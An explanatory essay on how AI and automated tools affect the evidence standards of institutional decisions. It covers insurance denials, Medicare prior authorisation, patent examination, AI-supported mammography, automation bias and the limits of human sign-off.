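Insurers could lower their reversal rates without making better decisions. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. Its stated aim was to make the right decision earlier, partly by collecting better clinical information at the start. But if an insurer used such predictions to approve only the patients most likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while people too ill to fight a refusal were treated no better than before.

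### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's prediction tool

The same difficulty affects a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to a lawsuit that patients' families filed in November 2023. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the 90% figure covers only about one refusal in 500.

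The 0.2% figure may be too low for Medicare Advantage. A PBS report by Rogin gives the same figure for more than 49 million refusals by health insurers in 2021. Potter puts it at about 12% for Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, which would still leave most refusals unexamined.

The lawsuit is mainly about UnitedHealth's decisions to stop paying for patients already in nursing facilities, while the refusal rates the Senate published cover requests to enter one. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

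According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. In one case in the Senate report, the projected stay was 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said coverage ended on the 17th day. One percent of that projection is about four hours. A projection based on similar patients can be accurate on average and still be wrong for someone who heals slowly, much as Robodebt's averages were wrong for people with irregular pay.

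UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, who said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. This account and the claim UnitedHealth denies could both be accurate if a doctor formally made each decision but staff were under pressure to match the tool's projection.

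No court has decided this yet. Several of the families' claims failed because federal law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code or data. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review.

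The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Humana and Cigna face similar lawsuits.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR, which requires it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI.

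The case for more review is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but concludes that WISeR has mainly added obstacles and delayed care.

The contractors have a financial incentive to refuse requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". As safeguards, a human clinician must review every refusal, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

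The second safeguard depends on patients appealing. Suppose a contractor earns $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure. If one in ten wrongly refused patients wins an appeal, and the contractor loses its fee in those cases, a wrong refusal still earns it $450 on average, almost as much as a correct one. The loss L from a mistake in the earlier model has become a gain, so the fee gives the contractor no reason to demand strong evidence before refusing. Patients must then rely mainly on the clinician's review, but Cigna's doctors also signed every refusal, so a clinician's signature alone may not protect them.

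CMS can also discipline the contractors. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns that it questioned. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that about 1,000 pages of earlier records show widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports similar accounts from doctors and patients, while federal officials said that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs.

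These complaints and warning letters are good evidence of delays. They are weaker evidence about the standard for refusing care, because people whose requests went smoothly have little reason to complain, and a new programme may have start-up problems that it later fixes. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July the Senate voted along party lines to let the pilot continue (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

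## What happens to standards when each decision gets less human time?

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim they refused, but outsiders can't tell how many of those refusals were wrong. Patent examination and breast screening offer better evidence, because researchers have compared decisions made with more and less human time and checked how they turned out. American patent examiners granted more patents, and probably weaker ones, when they had fewer hours per application. In a Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading and found more cancers.

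### Fewer hours with each promotion

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. Before granting one, an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to check that the invention is new and not obvious. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search and any correspondence with the applicant.

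The patent office sets the expected hours per application according to the examiner's field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at the junior grade GS-7 and 23.4 at the senior grade GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Experienced examiners should work faster, so less time needn't mean worse decisions.

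In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions made between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so differences between lenient and strict examiners couldn't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of specialists, so a promoted examiner shouldn't receive stronger applications than before.

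Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience. The office as a whole granted 68% of applications.

Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of prior art found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by two to five percentage points from an average of 55%. Obviousness fell by about five percentage points as a share of their reasons for rejection, from an average of 45%.

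Obviousness takes the longest to establish. An examiner can show that a suitcase with a built-in scale isn't new by finding one earlier document that describes the whole thing, but to show that it's obvious, she might need one patent for a suitcase, another for a luggage scale, and a reason why a designer would have combined them. Rejections on other grounds didn't decline in the same way, which suggests that examiners were short of time for the hardest part of the job.

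### Were the extra patents weaker?

Senior examiners' higher grant rate could mean that junior examiners were too strict. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman used about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% of the patents succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to do so than patents the same examiners granted at GS-7.

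That fall is in the average, so the extra patents must have done much worse. Suppose an examiner grants 54 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and 73 at GS-14, and the share of her patents that succeed abroad falls from half to 43%. Her successes rise from 27 to about 31, so only four of the 19 extra patents succeed abroad. If she grants only ten extra patents, in line with the lower estimate, almost none of them succeed. These figures are rough, since inventors who apply in three places aren't typical.

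Rejection abroad doesn't prove that a patent is invalid in the United States, and more than half of the American patents in this group failed at one or both foreign offices. But a small difference between countries' rules would affect an examiner's patents both before and after her promotion, so it can't easily explain why the success rate fell.

Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would reduce the number of patents granted by 40,000 to 45,000 a year. Lemley argued in 2001 that extra examination might not be worth paying for, because only a small fraction of patents ever reach court, where judges can examine them closely. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

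### Time, experience or supervision

Examiners gain experience as they get less time per application, but experience alone seems to make them stricter, perhaps because they get better at finding grounds for rejection. When Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five percentage points below its level on reaching that grade. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents, but it compared different examiners at one point in time and had no data on promotions.

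Changes in supervision are harder to rule out as a cause. The last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval. The office reviews more of their work than usual before each of these promotions. According to Patent Progress (2018), a blog that campaigns for patent reform, the share of decisions that were allowances fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% during this closer review and then rebounded. Some of the increase at the last two promotions may therefore come from examiners relaxing once the review ended. That can't explain the increases at earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision didn't change, although supervisors may have informally checked less.

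Another objection is that senior examiners have learned a quicker way to reach a sound decision. When a claim is slightly too broad, an examiner can reject it and wait for the applicant to narrow it, or agree on the change with the applicant and grant the patent straight away. In his thesis, *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019), Wilson-deGrazia found that these agreed amendments mostly account for senior examiners' higher approval rate at the first decision, without a loss of quality. He and two colleagues later published the work as *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (2021).

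Learning is a good reason not to treat a quick approval as careless. But it explains approvals at the first decision, whereas Frakes and Wasserman measured whether the application ever succeeded. Wilson-deGrazia also found that examination quality differed between junior examiners and those at GS-14. Learning may therefore explain much of the speed without explaining why more of the patents failed abroad.

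Matcham is more positive about the system as a whole. His model in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* implies that screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated. Both findings could be true, since motivated examiners can still have too little time.

### Software that led to more recalls

In breast screening, radiologists look for signs of cancer in X-ray images called mammograms. If they see something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. The recall rate therefore depends on how suspicious a mammogram must look before the programme recalls her.

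In 1998 American regulators approved computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists to check. At seven facilities that adopted it by 2002, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

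The software put up to four marks on a typical mammogram, and it made nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer. It didn't save the radiologists any reading, because they still had to examine the whole image and then consider the marks. It made suspicions easier to raise but not much more accurate, and the selection threshold fell.

Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At the centres that adopted the software, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, while the share of cancers detected didn't change. The rise in recalls amounts to 5,000 more for every million mammograms, with no clear benefit.

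### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that only one radiologist needed to read. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening.

The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of cancers detected by screening were in this top tenth. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes several precautions. The AI marked suspicious areas only on mammograms scoring 8 or more, and radiologists looked at the image without the marks first. Only radiologists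 with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported these results:

| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 765 | 772 |

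The AI-supported group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the standard screening group, in which about a quarter of recalled women had cancer. By the test of marginal cases, this is better sorting rather than a lower threshold, even though radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The time saved may be less than 44%, because radiologists may look longer at an image when they know nobody else will check it.

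The trial mainly tested whether radiologists missed more cancers. It did this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in exchange for the reduced workload.

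*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. That was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

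Finding more cancers is a benefit only if some of them would have done harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the rest would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. The second possibility is a particular concern for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI support and 45 without. As with the extra gallbladder operations, some of the extra treatment may have been unnecessary.

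### Routine screening in Germany

MASAI used one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered a more varied group of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared one that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted a second look.

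Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those working without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Radiologists using AI spent longest on the mammograms that the software flagged as highly suspicious, with a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on those without a label and 16 seconds on those labelled normal.

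The German study's result for recalls depends heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had read the mammograms labelled normal with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, so the two groups weren't alike. Vara, which makes the software, also employed some of the researchers. The study is useful evidence that AI support can work outside a trial, but MASAI is more reliable evidence on whether it changes the threshold.

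Denmark's breast screening programme also found more cancers after it introduced AI, even though radiologists did less reading. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, their reading fell by about a third, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

### The easy way to close a file

The patent office cut examiners' hours on every application, simple or difficult. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did less reading mainly where the software had found little risk, and two radiologists still read the tenth of mammograms most likely to show cancer. An institution that can tell easy cases from hard ones can save time with much less damage to its decisions.

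The effect of cutting review time also depends on which decision is the default when time runs out. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must find and explain a reason to reject it but needs to explain almost nothing to grant it. Suppose 46 of every 100 applications are for obvious inventions. With 20 hours for each application, an examiner can prove this for 40 of them, so she grants 60 patents, six of them undeserved. With ten hours, she can prove it for only 28, so she grants 72 patents, 18 of them undeserved. She applies the same legal test and may be just as conscientious, but the office has in effect lowered the standard of evidence for granting a patent.

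When there is less time for each decision, decisions drift towards whichever outcome needs the least work. If patent applicants had to prove that their inventions weren't obvious, and examiners rejected any application they hadn't finished checking, less time would lead to more rejections. Under Robodebt, the outcome that needed the least work was a debt, because the department treated a missing answer as proof that money was owed. To predict how less time will affect an institution's decisions, we need to know what it does with cases that nobody has examined properly.

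In screening, a rushed radiologist's easiest option is usually to clear the woman, so the main danger is a missed cancer. But many missed cancers later show up in cancer registries, and screening programmes can find out within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer. MASAI's researchers also set a minimum detection rate of 3 per 1,000 women and checked it partway through the trial.

A bad patent may cause no visible trouble for years, and most bad patents never reach court. The patent office's own checks were also weak. Patent Progress reports that supervisors had to review at least four of an examiner's decisions a year, out of an average of 73, but calculated the error rate by dividing the errors they found by all 73. An examiner who got all four reviewed decisions wrong would have an official error rate under 5.5%, which the office rated "commendable".

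The two fields differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. American radiologists could also learn which recalled women had cancer, yet their recalls still rose with computer-aided detection, so tracking outcomes isn't enough by itself. The quality of the software must explain part of MASAI's success, but the trial's results are still strong evidence that less human time doesn't always lower the standard.

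### AI search at the patent office

In the model described earlier, the work of processing a case discourages an institution from acting. In patent examination, most of the work goes into refusing applications, so reducing it could raise the standard rather than lower it. If AI could find the relevant prior art in minutes, the examiner with ten hours might again be able to reject 40 obvious inventions instead of 28.

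Since at least 2022, US patent examiners have had an AI tool that finds similar patents, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). In October 2025 the patent office began a pilot that also gave AI search results to applicants. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) explains that participants would receive a ranked list of up to ten relevant documents before examination began and could then narrow or abandon their applications.

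The USPTO (2026) wanted at least 3,200 applications and extended the pilot from April to June 2026, but by mid-April it had received only 169 requests to take part. It accepted 76 and has since closed the pilot, according to Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton's *AI Use at the USPTO*. With so few applications, even a ten-point change in the grant rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The patent office hasn't said clearly whether it would use the time saved for better searches or faster decisions. Its official notice, quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says the pilot should improve both "quality and efficiency". The office's director, John Squires, told Congress in March 2026 that the AI search assistant provides "quicker pathways to allowance" (Nixon Peabody, 2026). If the office cuts examiners' hours again because search tools have improved, examiners may have no more time than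 before to work out whether an invention is obvious, and granting the patent will still be the easiest way to finish.

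## Does a person who signs off on each decision hold the threshold?

A patent examiner with too little time still does the search and writes the decision herself. In many automated systems, the software does that work and an employee only approves the result. Because the employee can still refuse, the institution can say that a person makes every decision and that its evidence threshold hasn't changed. That is true only if the employee would notice a weak case and stop it.

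### Twenty-five seconds per case

Suppose a benefit agency has ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases, or 4,200 minutes in total. At 100 cases a day, each case gets 42 minutes. If software prepares 10,000 decisions a day and the same ten people must approve them all, each case gets 25 seconds.

| Cases a day | Time per case with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to keep 42 minutes per case |
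|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 minutes | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 minutes | 100 |
| 10,000 | 25 seconds | 1,000 |

Twenty-five seconds is about 20 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each claim they refused, and it is enough for some cases. The German radiologists described earlier spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that software had labelled normal. Harder cases take much longer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model averaged 519 seconds per written case and were not significantly faster than doctors without one. At that pace, the agency would need 206 reviewers.

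The ten reviewers could instead give 100 cases the full 42 minutes and approve the other 9,900 unread. If they chose the 100 at random and caught every mistake in them, they would correct about 1% of the software's mistakes. They would catch more by choosing the most doubtful cases, but the software alone would still set the threshold for the other 99%.

### Why people approve bad recommendations

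More time doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, and following the system's advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for people to oversee government software. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by software, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a clerk approve each decision. Another 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work. In one study he cites, police in London believed a facial recognition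 system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong advice, but not enough to hold the threshold. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

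Training doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, they scored about 28 points lower on those.

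People may accept an AI's wrong advice even when they have a reason to be careful. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that test whether someone will stop to question an intuitive answer. Participants accepted the AI assistant's wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of time pressure or incentives.

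Green cites experiments in which people trusted software's wrong recommendations more when it explained them, so asking for explanations may not be a remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports similar findings and adds that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. This is a particular problem for institutions that reserve human review for their most complicated cases.

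### Learning whom to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that experience with a bad system makes reviewers more sceptical of it only if somebody tells them when it was wrong.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of their answers with advice from a language model. For the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. Half the students learned the right answer after each question. These are the shares of students who gave up their correct answer after talking to the model:

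| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the students trusted an always-wrong model at least as much as an always-right one. The ten-point difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Feedback made them much warier of the bad model, but it also made them trust the good one so much that two-thirds gave up a correct answer when it finally gave a wrong one. Knowing a system's record helps an institution decide whether to use it, but a reviewer needs other evidence to spot the occasional case that a reliable system gets wrong.

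The researchers had told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so an ordinary recommendation should be easier to resist. Of the students who saw only a one-line hint with no argument, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Reviewers may therefore accept more mistakes from software that drafts a fluent justification for every decision than from software that shows only "approve" or "refuse".

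### When the reviewer knows more than the software

People do improve on software's decisions in some settings, and the best evidence comes from lending. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers used a platform that predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use their "expertise and private information".

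Suppliers that had the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of other suppliers' customers. These suppliers didn't lend more overall, so the improvement came from moving credit between customers. Credit risk improved only among private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, the firms on which the software had the least data. Among customers that several suppliers were competing for, sales orders rose but credit risk got worse. Like the car lender's underwriters, staff with a reason to win business used their discretion to accept weaker cases.

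Private information may not explain the gains. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, points out that suppliers made the biggest changes for newer customers, whom they had known for less time. The slider may have worked partly by drawing attention to the credit limits. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not people with software.

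However, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a company that lends to small businesses, supports the role of private information. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

Reviewers can also catch mistakes in their own field of expertise. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of a medical language model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, such as a scan finding that nobody had recorded. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted these, and combining the model with their review led to fewer errors overall. They could check a claim about a scan against the scan itself, but a clerk who sees only the software's summary of a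 file can't do this.

### Radiologists who had better information and did no better

A reviewer with useful knowledge may not improve a decision if they combine that knowledge badly with the software's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

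The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. Clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the panel's. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, because they improved assessments when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition but worsened them when it was unsure. Radiologists averaged 2.79 minutes per patient and took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions.

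The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading. If a faint shadow leads a radiologist to suspect disease and the AI also reports a raised risk, she takes the AI's report as separate evidence and becomes more confident, but the AI may be reacting to the same shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own assessment would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Because the radiologists didn't combine the two correctly, the researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

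These radiologists trusted the AI too little, while those in Dratsch's experiment trusted it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities, which may be easier to doubt. Either way, a radiologist's signature doesn't show that she gave the software's advice the right weight. Green cites studies suggesting that it can help to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. The MASAI breast-screening trial took a similar precaution.

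### Judges who kept their own standard

Judges have far more authority than a claims clerk, and they use it to depart from recommendations. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for some offenders, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the people the system recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

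The scores still affected sentencing. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges offset part of the intended change. The system rated young people as high-risk because they reoffend more, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only four.

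The reform produced no detectable fall in reoffending or in overall incarceration. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges were right to depart from the scores therefore depends on how much youth should count in a defendant's favour, which a prediction of reoffending can't settle. In the courts where the scores had most influence, judges exercising their discretion also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

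Sentences for sex offenders suggest that fear of blame matters too. Virginia's risk scores allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders and did not call for shorter ones for anyone, yet sentences fell on average. Many judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges cover to be lenient. If so, the scores changed the judges' threshold by changing who would take the blame, even though they gave judges no new power.

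### What a reviewer needs

Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the software as a rubber stamp, but frequent disagreement doesn't prove that review works. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and 50 of those refusals would be wrong. A reviewer overturns 60 of the recommendations, or 6%. If she has no useful information, she will correct about three of the 50 wrong refusals and approve 57 claims that should have been refused. If she has medical records that the software never saw, the same 60 reversals might correct 45 wrong refusals and wrongly approve only 15 claims.

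To hold the threshold, a reviewer needs information the software lacks, or at least direct access to the evidence behind its recommendation. She also needs time to examine it, authority to refuse, protection from penalties for disagreeing, and feedback on her mistakes. Nobody has tested all five together, and the doctors in Pakistan show that time and freedom to disagree aren't enough.

An institution can penalise disagreement without meaning to. Suppose approving a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes ten minutes of written explanation. If a reviewer has 25 seconds per case, each rejection takes the time allotted to 24 cases, so a daily quota discourages her from objecting even if no manager complains. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged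 to question the AI's recommendations.

A reviewer who takes the blame for the software's mistakes has a reason to be careful, but she can't catch them without time and evidence. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green argues that this kind of blame protects the managers and vendors who chose the system. Investigators had also handled many of the fraud findings that Michigan later reversed.

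Feedback is hardest to provide for adverse decisions, because of the selective labels problem described earlier. A loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal never learns that it was wrong, so she may keep trusting the software on similar applicants.

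## What does the evidence imply for institutions adopting AI now?

Most of the software described so far took a fixed kind of input, such as a credit record, a diagnosis code or an X-ray, and returned a score or a recommendation. Staff still read letters, weighed excuses and explained refusals. A language model can do all of that, and an agent (a language model that can also operate other software) can request a missing document, update the record and send the notice. Institutions can therefore stop waiting for human judgment in work that earlier software couldn't do, such as drafting regulations, reviewing computer code or deciding whether someone's social media posts justify cancelling a visa.

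Language models could raise the standard of institutional decisions. Robodebt averaged people's annual income. A language model could instead read a person's scanned payslips, detect that the pay stopped in June and draft a question to the employer. An agency could then check cases it used to decide without looking at the evidence. But a language model can also write a convincing debt notice without anyone having seen a payslip, which would cost the agency even less.

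### When software writes the reasons

Institutions often have to give written reasons when they decide against someone. Suppose a caseworker needs two hours to write a two-page explanation of each refusal. In a 40-hour week she can refuse at most 20 claims, so she has a reason to save refusals for clear cases. She also has to read the file, because it is hard to write two pages about a claim she hasn't read. If software drafts the explanation in seconds, she can refuse hundreds of claims a week without reading any of them.

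When a language model can write the reasons for a decision, those reasons are much weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case. Suppose an auditor believes that staff properly considered half of an agency's decisions. Without a model, staff wrote coherent reasons for 95% of the cases they considered and 20% of the cases they didn't. Reading coherent reasons then raises the auditor's confidence that someone considered the case from 50% to 83%. If a model makes the reasons coherent 95% of the time whether or not anyone considered the case, reading them leaves her confidence at 50%. She has to check something else, such as whether anyone phoned the claimant.

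### What to ask before automating a decision

An institution has more reason to automate decisions carefully when it pays for its own mistakes. CVS paid for its own wrong approvals and automated approvals cautiously, while online lenders with a full government guarantee had much less reason to be careful.

The effect of removing human review depends partly on whether the reviewers supplied evidence. The Federal Housing Administration seems to have lost little when it dropped manual underwriting for some borrowers, while Australia's welfare department no longer had the pay records that its staff used to request. An institution can find out in advance whether its reviewers supply evidence by asking them to note, for a few hundred cases, which facts they had to obtain from outside the file. If a phone call changed 30 of 300 decisions, software that reads only the file will probably make mistakes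 that staff would have avoided in about a tenth of cases.

An institution adopting AI needs to consider whether, and how soon, it will learn how its decisions turned out. A breast-screening programme can find out within weeks, but a patent office may never hear about a bad patent. A delay does more damage when an institution makes many decisions. An agency that sends 20,000 notices a week and discovers a fault after six months will have sent 520,000 by then.

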